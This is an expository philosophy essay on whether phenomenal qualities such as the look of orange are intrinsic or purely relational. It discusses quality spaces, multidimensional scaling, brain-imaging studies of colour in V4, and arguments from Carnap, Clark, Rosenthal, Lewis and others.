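# Structuralism about phenomenal character and the case for intrinsic qualia

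## The question and how a quality space is built

Structuralism about phenomenal character is a position in the philosophy of mind about what makes one experience feel different from another. Phenomenal character is what it is like to have an experience, such as the look of a ripe orange or the ache of a bruise. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, uses "qualia" for the properties that characterise experiences by what it is like to have them. The dispute is about whether those properties are intrinsic (roughly, an experience has them because of how it is in itself) or relational (it has them because of how it compares with other things), and Chalmers's definition leaves this open.

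Orange looks like something between red and yellow, resembles either of them more than it resembles turquoise, and is far from blue. Everyone in the debate accepts this. Relational structuralists hold that a complete list of such comparisons would leave out nothing about how orange looks. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, claims that a definition of orange can mention only its similarities to other colours, and that an orange patch only seems to present one self-contained quality. Intrinsicalists hold that the experience of orange also has a quality of its own, which the comparisons do not fully capture. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, argues that a person who had spent her life in a black-and-white room could learn every structural fact about seeing a rose and still not know what seeing one is like.

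Psychologists have been compiling and charting comparisons of this sort since at least 1860, and both camps take the charts seriously.

### From ratings to a map

Clark defines a quality space as an ordering of the qualities that one sense presents, in which more similar qualities lie closer together. Building one usually starts with people comparing pairs of stimuli. In the first of two experiments in *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (2026), participants saw two separate colour patches of equal size and rated their similarity on a four-point scale. Each person saw the pairs in a new random order. The experimenters included 400 repeated pairs to check whether people would give the same answer twice.

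Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, mention alternatives to direct rating, such as picking the odd one out of three samples or arranging samples so that similar ones sit together. Clark describes a method in which people judge only whether two samples match. If someone finds that x matches y and y matches z, but sees a difference between x and z, then the quality of y belongs between the other two. Enough small steps of this kind put the qualities in order.

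Suppose some people rate how different four colours look from one another, from 0 (no difference) to 100 (as different as colours get), and their average ratings are shown below. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 40 | 64 | 68 |
| Orange | 40 | 0 | 40 | 84 |
| Yellow | 64 | 40 | 0 | 68 |
| Blue | 68 | 84 | 68 | 0 |

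This is a dissimilarity matrix. The diagonal entries are zero because no colour differs from itself, and the lower half repeats the upper. Four colours therefore give six informative numbers, and a hundred would give 4,950.

The next step, multidimensional scaling, turns the table into a map. It assigns each colour a position so that the distances between positions match the ratings as closely as possible. In one common version, a computer squares the difference between rating and distance for each pair of colours, adds up the squares, and moves the points until no further move makes the total smaller.

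Four colours can be placed by hand. These four fit on a flat sheet but not on a straight line. If red were at 0 on a line and orange at 40, yellow, another 40 along, would be at 80, but in the table red and yellow are only 64 apart. On the sheet, red can go at (−32, 0), yellow at (32, 0), orange at (0, 24) and blue at (0, −60). By Pythagoras, the distance from red to orange is then √(32² + 24²) = 40, and from red to blue it is √(32² + 60²) = 68. Orange to blue is 24 + 60 = 84. All six distances match the table exactly. Real data never fit exactly, so the analyst has to judge how many dimensions to allow by checking how much misfit each extra one removes.

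Only the distances on such a map are meaningful. Rotating or flipping the map leaves them unchanged, so it doesn't matter that red is on the left.

### The colour solid

In the toy map, orange already bulges out from the line between red and yellow. Adding green, turquoise and purple continues the bend until the hues form a ring. If the samples also vary in vividness and lightness, the ring fills out into a solid. Hue is the angle around a central axis, saturation (how vivid rather than greyish the colour is) is the distance from the axis, and lightness is the height, from black at the bottom of the axis to white at the top. The solid is lopsided because hues differ in how light they look, with a vivid yellow looking lighter than a vivid blue (Paßler and Doerig 2024, *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*).

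The ring is surprising given the physics. Wavelengths of visible light run in a line, from about 400 to 700 nanometres. Yet violet, at the short end, looks more like red, at the long end, than green does, although green's wavelength is closer to red's. The purples between red and violet correspond to no single wavelength, and one makes them by mixing light from both ends. Newton drew the hues as a circle in 1704.

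The order of the hues is therefore not an order of wavelengths, even where the two agree. Light of 600 nanometres looks orange and does lie between 580 and 620. But many physically different mixtures of light look exactly the same orange, and Clark notes that there is no clear sense in which all these mixtures lie "between" all those that look red and all those that look yellow.

The ring probably comes from the visual system. The eye has three kinds of colour receptor. On what Clark calls the standard model, later stages recombine their signals into a lightness scale and two opposed colour scales, one running from yellow through grey to blue and the other from red through grey to green. A reading on each colour scale fixes a point on a plane with grey in the middle. Hue is the direction of that point from grey, so the hues form a ring. In 2000 Clark still regarded the match between these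 scales and particular nerve cells as tentative.

A colour space orders only the samples used to build it, so the phrase "the colour space" can mislead. Three dimensions are enough for coloured lights seen through a tube in a laboratory. None of those lights looks brown, because a patch looks brown only against a brighter surround. Gloss, mist and translucency each require further dimensions.

Quality spaces for other senses have other shapes, such as a helix for musical pitch and a tetrahedron for taste. Smell has been harder to map. In 1916 Hans Henning arranged odours in a prism, assuming six primary smells that he and two collaborators had settled on during a walk through a botanical garden. Paßler and Doerig report that researchers still disagree about how many dimensions smell has. The method is most useful in cases like this, where similarities are hard to predict. Anyone could guess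 that people will rate red close to orange and far from blue. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) observes that it is much harder to guess whether most people find a dry red wine more like a sweet red than like a dry white.

### The same construction in brains and machines

The method requires only a set of items and a number for every pair, so the numbers don't have to come from a person's ratings. If we record from a thousand neurons while someone looks at the same four colours, each colour yields a list of a thousand firing rates. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the distances between the four points form another dissimilarity matrix with six informative numbers. The pattern of distances between a system's internal states for different inputs is called its representational geometry.

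Researchers can then compare the two matrices to see how closely the neural values correlate with the ratings. In an example from Fleming and Shea, researchers can identify the colour a person is seeing equally well from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and in V4, a later area, but only the distances in V4 reflect the colour quality space. This suggests that V4 belongs to the basis of colour experience and V1 does not. The presence of colour information alone could not support that conclusion, because both areas contain it.

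Artificial neural networks lend themselves to this even better. Each layer of a network, as *Engineering Sentience* (2025) explains, provides a space in which the similarity of two activity patterns is simply the distance between two points. A neuroscientist samples a tiny fraction of the cells and puts up with noise, whereas an engineer with full access to a network can read off every unit for any input. (One can also just ask: colour ratings from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, reproduce features of the human map, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).)

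A complete map is therefore feasible for a machine, though not yet for a brain. Suppose a machine mapped in this way has experiences. If relations exhaust phenomenal character, and the distances between the machine's internal states correspond to similarities between its experiences, then someone with the map should be able to say what those experiences are like. If intrinsicalists are right, someone could know every distance exactly and still not know what the experiences are like. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, proposes that the structure of a system's experience depends on its Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input is changed slightly, and computes measures of that structure for several kinds of network. The hypothesis is that Jacobians shape the structure of experience, which is much weaker than the claim that experience is nothing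 but structure.

### What the numbers describe

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, give two reasons for thinking that the numerical distances on a map of a quality space are not in the experience itself. The first is that a mathematical distance is a real number, which mathematicians construct out of something like infinite sequences of fractions, and no feature of an experience resembles that. Taken alone, this argument proves too much, since a table isn't made of infinite sequences of fractions either, and it can still be a metre and a half long.

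Their second reason is better. The problem remains even if whole numbers replace the real numbers, so that distance just counts steps of similarity, because we do not experience two qualities as a definite number of steps apart. Orange looks more like red than like blue, but it does not look 40 units from red and 84 from blue, nor does blue look 2.1 times as far away.

Kleiner and Ludwig distinguish a structure *of* experience from one that merely describes experience. For a structure to be *of* experience, something in the experience has to change exactly when the structure does. For example, a person might see a reference colour chip between two others, with the left chip looking less like the reference than the right one does. If the left and right chips swap colours, the felt comparison reverses along with the ordering. Relative similarity therefore passes the test, but numerical distance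 fails it because we don't experience colours as a particular number of units apart.

This is a smaller problem for structuralists than it might seem. They can still use judgements of the form "more like this than like that", and some versions of multidimensional scaling use only the rank order of the ratings. Given enough colours, these versions still determine the map quite precisely, apart from its overall size. But structuralists cannot rest an argument on exact distances without saying what in experience those distances stand for. Another difficulty is that, as the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977, people's similarity judgements break rules that any true distance obeys, such as the rule that A must be as far from B as B is from A.

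The ratings are things people say and do, so Paßler and Doerig call quality spaces proxies for the structure of experience, perhaps the only ones available. These proxies can mislead. Moriguchi and colleagues scaled colour ratings from children and adults and reported subtle changes with age, but Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?*, replied that noisier answers from the younger children could explain the apparent changes. They also found it unclear what, if anything, the ratings could reveal about colour qualia.

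### Four claims about structure

People who call themselves structuralists about experience may mean different things. In a note he added to *Phenomenal Structuralism* in 2022, Chalmers distinguishes four claims. The methodological claim is that the science of consciousness should concentrate on structure, whether or not there is anything else. The epistemological claim is that structure is all we can know about experience. The conceptual claim, which goes further, is that the only true hypotheses about experience we can even entertain are structural. The ontological claim is that there is only structure.

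If there is only structure, then presumably there is nothing else to think about, and we cannot know what we cannot think about. Chalmers therefore takes the ontological claim to imply the conceptual one, and the conceptual claim to imply the epistemological one. The converse implications do not hold, because there might be non-structural facts that nobody can think about, or thoughts about such facts that we can have but never confirm.

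The in-between positions are appealing in physics, because an electron may have some inner nature that no experiment will ever reveal. They make much less sense for experience. If orange has a quality beyond its relations, people who see orange seem to know that quality and to think about it without difficulty.

Chalmers has some sympathy for a mild version of the methodological claim but rejects the ontological claim outright. The two positions are consistent because the inference from matching geometries to V4 works whether or not colour experiences have intrinsic qualities, as Fleming and Shea acknowledge. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, similarly distinguishes a "structural" approach, which describes experience with mathematical spaces, from a "structuralist" one, which adds that an experience's position in the space settles which experience it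 is. The colour solid is a structural description, so an intrinsicalist can accept it, however accurate it is. The dispute is over relational structuralism, the ontological claim that once the place of orange in the solid is fixed, there is no further fact about how orange looks.

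## What intrinsic and relational mean when applied to experience

Intrinsicalists think there is a further fact about how orange looks, a fact about the experience in itself. Philosophers have spent decades trying to define "in itself", mostly using examples such as being cubical and being an uncle, and their definitions need some changes before they fit experiences.

### Duplicates and lonely cubes

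Mass is intrinsic and weight is not, since a brick would have the same mass on the Moon as on Earth but about a sixth of the weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) includes a standard test from the philosopher David Lewis, on which a property is intrinsic if perfect duplicates never differ in whether they have it. Every perfect copy of a brick has the brick's mass, wherever the copy is, but a perfect copy of an uncle may have no nieces or nephews and so not be an uncle.

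If "perfect duplicate" just means "thing with the same intrinsic properties", the test is circular. In 1986 Lewis avoided this by defining duplicates through fundamental properties, such as the mass and charge of particles. Two things are duplicates if we can pair off their parts so that paired parts have the same fundamental properties and stand in the same fundamental relations. This definition works well for objects like bricks but is less helpful for experiences, because some philosophers think that phenomenal qualities are themselves fundamental, and anyone applying the definition must first decide whether to count them as such.

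In 1998 Rae Langton and Lewis offered an account that was meant to assume less. They call an object lonely if nothing else exists except its parts and things that exist necessarily, such as numbers, and accompanied otherwise. Whether an object has an intrinsic property shouldn't depend on whether it is accompanied, so it should be possible for a lonely object to have the property or lack it, and likewise for an accompanied object. Being a cube passes this test, but being six metres from a rhododendron fails because a lonely object has no rhododendron around it.

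Langton and Lewis saw that the four cases are not quite enough. The property of being either a lonely cube or an accompanied non-cube also passes, yet a lonely cube would lose it as soon as a second object appeared. They therefore added that the property must not be disjunctive, which roughly means an either-or compound of more natural properties. In the final version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, properties that meet both conditions are "basic intrinsic". Duplicates are things that share all their basic intrinsic properties, and a property is intrinsic if duplicates never differ in it.

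### Whether being conscious is intrinsic

Theodore Sider pointed out in *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties* (2001) that many everyday properties pass Langton and Lewis's test without being intrinsic. One of his examples is House-minus, which is all of a house except one window. House-minus would have been a house if the window had never existed, but it isn't one, since otherwise everyone who owned a house would own thousands. Whether something is a house therefore depends on what is attached to it. Sider calls such properties "maximal", which means roughly that large parts of a thing with the property do not have the property themselves.

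Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, argued that being conscious is maximal too. He was responding to an argument that Trenton Merricks published in 1998. In Merricks's example, Mary has lost her right index finger. Martha is just like her but still has the finger, and "Martha-minus" is all of Martha except that finger. Mary and Martha-minus are alike atom for atom, and Mary is conscious. Merricks denied that Martha-minus is conscious, because if she were, Martha minus a toe or minus a single atom would be conscious too, and there would be thousands of conscious beings in Martha's chair. So if being conscious is intrinsic, two things can match in every atom and still differ intrinsically.

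Sider preferred to give up the assumption that being conscious is intrinsic. An exact copy of Martha-minus, alone in the universe, would have a working brain and would surely be conscious. The original doesn't count as conscious only because it is attached to a finger. Sider conceded that one finger, or one atom, cannot make the difference between having a full mental life and having none. Martha-minus therefore has what Sider calls consciousness*, an intrinsic property that is the same as consciousness but without the maximality requirement.

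Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, replied that this brings back the thousands of beings under another name, since each has all the phenomenology of a conscious person. A haircut would destroy some of them, and Martha could not tell by introspection whether she was conscious or merely conscious*.

Merricks seems right that calling the many beings in the chair conscious* doesn't make it any less strange that they are there. But the dispute matters little for phenomenal character, because on Sider's proposal, as Merricks observes, the conscious and the merely conscious* don't differ in how things feel. Being conscious could be extrinsic, as being a house is, even if the look of orange is wholly intrinsic. Martha-minus lacks only separateness from a finger, which has nothing to do with the similarity of orange to red, so the case doesn't support relational structuralism. The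 conflict does arise, however, for theories of consciousness. In *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, Mørch (2019) discusses it as an objection to integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a maximum of a certain quantity, and argues that other theories face the problem too.

### Intrinsic to what?

Much of the confusion in this area comes from not saying what a property is supposed to be intrinsic *to*. Having longer legs than arms, for example, depends on how a person's limbs compare, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it also seems to be a matter of how the person is in themselves. The property is therefore both relational and intrinsic to the person, though it is not intrinsic to the legs.

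The same goes for a neural network. Suppose a network's internal state for orange lies nearer to its state for red than to its state for blue. An exact copy of the network, alone in the universe, would have the same geometry, because its wiring determines which state each input would produce. The geometry is therefore intrinsic to the network but not to the orange state. Engineers could in principle retrain the network so that red produced a very different pattern of activity while orange produced exactly the same one as before. The orange state would then no longer be near the red state, though it would not have changed in itself, much as Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died, wherever she was.

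If phenomenal character is intrinsic to the subject, exact copies of a brain or a machine would have the same experiences in any surroundings. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske deny that it is intrinsic, because they think experience depends partly on the subject's history or environment. A relational structuralist could accept or reject Dretske's view.

We can also ask whether the character of a single experience is intrinsic to it, so that orange would look the same to a subject whatever other experiences they had or could have. A relational structuralist has more reason to deny this, since the network's orange state shows how something can lose its place in a structure while staying the same in itself.

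Finally, we can ask whether the quality itself, the orange look that many experiences share, is intrinsic or relational. Someone could hold that being two kilograms consists entirely in ratios to other masses, such as being twice one kilogram. They could still agree that a brick would have a mass of two kilograms if there were no other bricks, because the ratios hold between masses and not between bricks. Similarly, a structuralist could grant that an orange experience would look orange even if nobody ever had another experience, and still insist that orange is nothing more than a place among the possible qualities.

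Some disputes about whether experience is intrinsic are therefore verbal. If one philosopher calls phenomenal character intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on the brain, and another calls it relational, meaning that brain states get their qualities from their relations to one another, both can be right. They disagree only if they are talking about the same level. The level of the quality matters most for relational structuralism, because a structuralist can accept that experience is intrinsic at the other two levels and still hold that there is nothing more to orange than its relations.

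### Internal and external relations

If orange is a place among other qualities, its similarities to them make it what it is, but if it has a nature of its own, that nature presumably explains the similarities. We need to know what kind of relation similarity is to see how these options differ.

A relation is internal if the natures of the things related alone settle whether it holds. If one person is 190 centimetres tall and another is 160, the first is taller, whatever else is true. *Distinguishing Internal, External and Grounded Relations* follows a 1910 remark by Bertrand Russell in defining a relation as external if exact copies of the two things could fail to stand in it. Distance seems to be external, because two bricks that are a metre apart could have exact copies that are a mile apart.

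By this test phenomenal similarity seems internal, and Broi's *Revelation and Phenomenal Relations* describes this as the usual view. We can't imagine two experiences that look exactly like our experiences of orange and red but resemble each other no more than orange resembles blue. If the resemblance has changed, at least one of the colours must look different.

However, Davies (2014) points out in *The Inscrutability of Colour Similarity* that similarity depends heavily on context. A pale orange may be closer to a deep orange in hue but closer to a pale yellow in lightness. Similarity is an internal relation only once we have specified the respect in which we are comparing things.

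Even if the natures of orange and red settle how alike they are, intrinsicalism does not follow, because those natures might themselves be relational. Clementz makes the general point that a relation might be essential to a thing without resting on any non-relational property. Tuesday, for example, must come between Monday and Wednesday because being Tuesday is just having that place in the week, not because of some intrinsic property of the day.

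Intrinsicalists and relational structuralists disagree about the order of explanation. Intrinsicalists hold that orange and red each have their own quality, and that these qualities determine how alike they are, just as two people's heights determine who is taller. Relational structuralists hold that the similarities come first, and that orange is whatever occupies a certain place in the pattern of similarities, as Tuesday is whatever day occupies a certain place in the week.

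The duplicate test cannot decide between the two views. On both, orange could not fail to resemble red, and the test has trouble with properties that never vary. For example, everything has the property of being such that there are numbers (assuming that numbers exist necessarily). Duplicates never differ in this property, so the test counts it as intrinsic, although a brick hardly has it because of how the brick is. Orange's resemblance to red would pass the test for the same reason. To separate the two views, we have to ask what explains what, as well as what could vary.

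Whether qualities or similarities come first affects what is possible. If everyone grew ten centimetres overnight, everyone's height would change, but every difference in height would stay the same. This is possible because heights come first. The days of the week can't change in this way, because if every day moved along by one, we would have the same week as before. If the qualities of experience come first, it is at least a sensible question whether all of them could differ while every similarity between them stayed the same, whereas if the similarities come first, this is impossible.

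An intrinsicalist doesn't have to say that different sets of qualities could fit the same structure. Perhaps only one set could fit a structure as asymmetrical as the colour solid. Intrinsicalists and structuralists would then agree about what is possible and disagree only about whether the qualities explain the structure or the structure explains the qualities.

### Relations inside one experience

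The relations discussed so far hold between one quality and another, or between the experiences that have them. Relations also hold within a single experience. When someone sees an orange patch to the left of a blue one, the patches appear together and in contrast, as parts of one visual experience. In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) distinguish how the parts of an experience fit together from how whole experiences, or qualities in different experiences, compare. They look for a mathematical framework that would join these two kinds of structure.

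Relational structuralism is about comparisons between experiences, but the usual data do not separate these from comparisons within a single experience. People who rate two colour patches shown together are comparing parts of one experience. Researchers then use the ratings to relate colours that people might see on different days. This is probably harmless for plain patches on a grey screen, but not in general, because the parts of an experience affect one another. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues mention that the saturation of a colour can influence how large a thing looks and apparent lighting can change how a colour looks.

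Such effects don't show that colour qualities are relational. The brighter surround that brown needs may be a condition for experiencing the quality without being part of what the quality is. A stretched rubber band has its shape because hands are pulling it, but many philosophers would still count the shape as intrinsic to the band. Moran, in *Living without microphysical supervenience*, responds similarly to Merricks's puzzle, holding that consciousness is an intrinsic property even though whether something has it depends on extrinsic factors.

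The two kinds of structure may also be connected. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, whose authors support integrated information theory, proposes that the inner structure of experiences grounds the relations between them. Orange would then resemble red because of how each is put together, just as two chords can sound alike because they share notes. The qualities would be prior to the relations between experiences, as intrinsicalists say, but would themselves consist of relations within each experience.

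### Two ways of being intrinsic

Whether such a quality counts as "intrinsic" is a version of an old question about matter. Descartes held that matter is nothing but extension in space. A sphere's size and shape seem intrinsic, but Leibniz objected that extension is only a matter of having many parts that exist together and are joined to one another. Being one of many and being joined to something are relations. The same objection applies to the parts, since Descartes gave them nothing but extension either, and to their parts, without end.

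Pereboom (2010), in *Structuralism, Anti-Structuralism and Objectivity*, bases a set of definitions on this objection. A purely extrinsic property has no intrinsic aspect, and being to the left of something is probably an example. Being wise is extrinsic but not purely so, because it involves a certain level of intelligence as well as a comparison with other people. An intrinsic property is comparatively intrinsic if a thing's having it reduces to the thing's parts having purely extrinsic properties, and absolutely intrinsic otherwise.

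If Leibniz was right, a sphere's extension is only comparatively intrinsic. In *Russellian Monism and Ignorance of Non-structural Properties*, Mendelow suggests the roundness of a partless sphere as an example of an absolutely intrinsic property, because the sphere has no parts to arrange. Objects with parts can have absolutely intrinsic properties too. Pereboom gives the example of force. If a body has force because its parts do, and those parts have force because their own parts do, the analysis might continue forever without reaching anything purely extrinsic. The quiddities that some philosophers believe underlie mass and charge would also be absolutely intrinsic.

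Mendelow uses a later version of Pereboom's definition, on which a property counts as comparatively intrinsic if purely extrinsic properties necessitate it. The earlier version, which requires the property to reduce to purely extrinsic properties, is better for phenomenal qualities. Suppose that a certain arrangement of parts could never occur without an orange look. The later definition would count the look as comparatively intrinsic for that reason alone, even if the look were something over and above the arrangement. The earlier definition would not, because the look would then not reduce to the arrangement.

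If we consider a single subject, so that differences in environment don't matter, and fix the respects in which we compare colours, orange resembles red more than it resembles blue. Intrinsicalists say that this is because of what orange, red and blue are each like. Relational structuralists say that being orange is nothing more than having such resemblances. Intrinsicalists then have to say whether what orange is like is absolutely intrinsic or reduces to relations among parts of the experience, perhaps parts too fine to notice.

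## Relational structuralism: quality as a place in a space of similarities

### Carnap's single relation

In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to describe experience using little more than similarity. His basic items were whole moments of experience, each including everything a person sees, hears and feels at once, and he tried to derive qualities from the similarities between them. All the moments in which someone sees orange in the same part of the visual field are alike in that way, so Carnap hoped to find orange by looking for the largest groups of moments in which every member resembles every other. Part of the appeal was that two people can compare the patterns of similarity in their experiences, even though they can't compare the experiences directly.

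Nelson Goodman later objected that a single relation of similarity is not enough to identify qualities. Suppose one moment contains an orange patch and a hum, another contains the hum and a smell of coffee, and a third contains the smell and the patch. Any two of these moments are similar, so Carnap's method groups all three under one quality, although no quality is common to them all. The method can also miss a quality. If someone never sees orange without hearing the hum, the orange moments are only part of the larger group of humming moments, so the method doesn't identify orange as a separate quality.

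These are problems for Carnap's method more than for structuralism. As Chalmers points out, a structuralist can use several relations, one for each respect in which experiences are alike, and can let similarity come in degrees. Quality spaces do both. Part of Goodman's worry remains when there are few experiences to compare. If someone only ever has two experiences, and they differ in every respect, a structuralist can say very little else about either of them.

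### Clark's definition of orange

Clark begins with a practical difficulty about colour words. Given an array of greenish chips, people can reliably pick the one that looks neither yellowish nor bluish, but different people pick different chips. Otto's choice may look bluish to Sally, and hers may look yellowish to him. So no list of chips or lights could define pure green for everybody. But people share a pattern, since each of them sees some chip as purely green, and it lies between the yellowish greens and the bluish ones. Clark compares this to the way we can find anyone's nose by its place on the face, though hardly any two noses have the same shape.

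A definition of orange in terms of red and yellow looks circular if the definitions of red and yellow mention orange. Clark avoids this by defining all the colours at once. We write down every similarity among them in one long sentence, then replace each colour name with a variable. The result, called a Ramsey sentence, begins "there are qualities x, y and z such that y is between x and z". Orange is whatever fills the place of y in the full sentence.

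Paul Boghossian and David Velleman objected in 1991 to treating colours as places in an order, because a single orange patch doesn't look as though it has redder and yellower neighbours. If people don't see colours as places, structuralists have to explain what people do see that lets anyone put the colours in order. Clark answers that someone can see a colour that has a place without seeing that it has one. Experimenters need three numbers to describe which patches a person can tell apart, but those numbers don't have to be part of how a patch looks. This is a good answer, but intrinsicalists can use it too. They can say that a colour quality is like a person's height, which gives the person a place in the order of heights that nobody can see by looking at that person alone.

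Clark therefore needs a further reason to deny that orange has a quality of its own, especially as he admits that it seems to. He compares colour qualities to weight, which also seems to belong to a bag of groceries by itself. His most vivid evidence is an experiment that Hans Wallach published in 1948. Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen and used a second projector to surround it with a ring of light. When he brightened the ring, the disc looked darker, although its own light had not changed. Observers then adjusted one of two such discs, each with its own ring, until the two looked the same grey. They chose settings at which the ratio of disc brightness to ring brightness was about the same for both, even when one disc reflected up to ten times as much light as the other. So the grey, which seems to belong to the disc alone, depends on how bright the disc is relative to its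 ring.

That ratio is between amounts of light, but relational structuralism is about similarities between grey and other qualities. A warning lamp that comes on only when one pan of a scale is heavier than the other responds to a relation between the pans, but being lit is still a state of the lamp.

The same reply applies to Clark's more general argument from how receptors work. A cone in the eye that responds best to light of 430 nanometres responds perhaps half as strongly to light of 480, so light at 480 has the same effect on it when it is twice as intense. A single cone therefore can't distinguish a change of wavelength from a change of intensity, so the visual system has to compare the responses of different kinds of cone. Clark infers that from then on the system works only with relations. Perhaps it does, but a comparison can produce a state with a character of its own.

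### Rosenthal's space of discriminations

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, builds quality spaces without asking people what their experiences are like. He thinks that people judge their own experiences less accurately than they judge coloured objects, and that nobody can check independently whether a person has had the same quality twice. His procedure starts with any sample and changes it physically until a person can only just tell the new sample from the old one. Psychologists call this step a just noticeable difference, and often require the person to notice it on at least half the trials. Repeating the step in every direction until the samples are no longer perceptible produces a bounded space.

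Rosenthal argues that to tell two samples apart, a person must have a different mental quality for each. People can sometimes discriminate between things they report not seeing, for instance by guessing correctly more often than chance, so he concludes that mental qualities can occur unconsciously. A state's place in the space therefore determines which quality it has, but not whether it is like anything to be in that state. Rosenthal says that the subjective appearance of red consists in what it is like to see something red, so for conscious qualities the space also describes the appearances.

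Rosenthal criticises Clark and most recent structuralists for relying on introspective judgements of similarity. This seems a little unfair to Clark, who bases much of his ordering on which samples people can match or tell apart, but it is a fair criticism of experiments that use similarity ratings. Discrimination tests, however, measure only what people can do, so an intrinsicalist will say that Rosenthal has mapped the roles qualities play in perception and not the qualities themselves. He replies that there is no serious reason to treat the way qualities appear to us as more fundamental than their role in perceiving. The two sides start from different assumptions about which is more fundamental.

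### Neurophenomenal structuralism

Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, combine structuralism with neuroscience in a position they call neurophenomenal structuralism. It assumes that an experience is the experience it is because of its place in a structure, not because of any intrinsic property, and that structure in the brain mirrors this structure of experience. For colour, this mirroring requires only that similar colours go with similar patterns of neural activity.

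More exactly, they expect a mapping from neural states to experiences that preserves the relations and leaves no experience out. Several neural states may correspond to one experience, because someone who loses a few neurons can presumably still see colours as before. Fink and colleagues derive a test from this: a brain area can be the basis of colour experience only if its states share the structure of that experience.

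In the 2021 paper they sympathise with the claim that phenomenal character consists only of relations, but mostly discuss method instead. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, defends the claim as part of a physicalist view of the mind. He limits it to what he calls specific consciousness, meaning what a conscious experience is like, as opposed to whether a state is conscious at all. On his account, to see red is to be at a certain location among all possible colour experiences and to be the target of some general mechanism that makes states conscious.

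Lyre leaves that mechanism to other theories, such as global workspace theory, on which a state becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to other processes. So finding a map with the structure of colour space in some system doesn't prove that the system experiences anything, since a paint manufacturer's chart has roughly that structure too. Lyre doesn't think that adding the mechanism brings back intrinsic qualia, because the mechanism would at best be intrinsic to the whole system and not to a particular state.

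### Eight hues in a scanner

Fink and colleagues apply their test to Brouwer and Heeger's (2009) study, *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*. Five people lay in a brain scanner while eight hues appeared in random order for a second and a half each. The hues were equally light, equally far from grey, and evenly spaced around a ring in CIELAB, a standard colour space whose distances are meant to match perceived differences. The participants watched a stream of letters in the middle of the screen and pressed a button whenever a black K came straight after a white K, so they were not judging the colours.

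The researchers trained a program on the patterns of brain activity from all but one of the scanning runs, then used it to predict the hues in the remaining run. When they pooled the data from all five people, the predictions from the early visual area V1 were 93 per cent correct, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance, and no other area gave more accurate predictions.

Brouwer and Heeger then reduced each area's patterns to the two dimensions along which they varied most and plotted the hues. In V4 and a neighbouring area called VO1, similar hues produced similar patterns, and the hues fell in roughly their order around the colour ring, which they did not do in V1. They also left one hue at a time out of the training data and tried to recover it with a different model. Accuracy in V1 fell from 81 per cent for familiar hues to 45 per cent for new ones, while accuracy in V4 was almost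 as high for new hues as for familiar ones. We would expect the V4 result if a new hue's pattern there lies between those of its neighbours.

Brouwer and Heeger were studying colour representation in the brain, not consciousness, but Fink and colleagues take their result to favour V4 over V1 as the basis of colour experience.

V4 may not be as special as the human study suggests. The ring came from a standard colour space, not from the participants' own judgements. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, warns that analysts choose how many dimensions to keep, and the brain may not work with those dimensions. Brouwer and Heeger again found V4 the best match in 2013, using a different colour space. But *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* reports regions arranged in order of hue in V2 as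 well as V4, and decoding that improved from V1 to V4 instead of getting worse. The discrepancy may be because this study used monkeys and a different imaging method.

Even if similarities in V4 activity perfectly matched similarities among colour experiences, this would not favour relational structuralism over intrinsicalism. If experiences of orange and red are alike because of their intrinsic natures, we should also expect the brain to produce them in similar ways. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that a believer in qualia could accept that each experience has a unique place in the structure and deny only that this place makes the experience what it is.

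Lyre illustrates the difference with three objects that are 3, 4 and 5 metres from one another. Each has a different pair of distances to the other two, so we can pick out any one of them by its distances alone, but we cannot work out from them whether it is a tree or a lamp post.

### What the Yoneda lemma proves

In 2021 Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Hayato Saigo proposed a mathematical basis for defining experiences by their relations. They appealed to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, which studies objects through the arrows between them. An arrow can be a function from one set to another, or simply the fact that one number is less than or equal to another. The lemma implies that if the arrows into one object match the arrows into another, from every object in the category, then the two objects are isomorphic. (The matching also has to respect what happens when we follow one arrow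 after another.)

The proof is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the numbers less than or equal to a are exactly those less than or equal to b. Since a is less than or equal to itself, it is also less than or equal to b. Likewise, b is less than or equal to a, so they are equal. The general proof works the same way. Every object has an arrow to itself, and the matching turns the ones for a and b into an arrow from a to b and an arrow from b to a, each of which undoes the other.

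A similar result holds for distances between colours. In the invented table of ratings for red, orange, yellow and blue, each row lists one colour's distances from all four. Each colour is at distance zero only from itself, so no two rows are the same, and a colour's full set of distances identifies it. But this works only if we know which column is which. Without the headings, the distances don't distinguish red from yellow, because both are 40 from orange, 68 from blue and 64 from each other. The real colour solid is less symmetrical and may not allow two colours to be swapped in this way. Even so, things other than colours could have the same pattern of distances.

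The lemma identifies an object only up to isomorphism, which leaves open what the object contains. Any two sets with three members are isomorphic, even if one contains planets and the other prime numbers. Since the lemma applies to sets, and sets have members, it cannot show that things we can identify by their relations have nothing inside them. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* therefore takes the lemma as a reason to think that comparisons reveal something about redness itself, while maintaining that redness has an inner structure.

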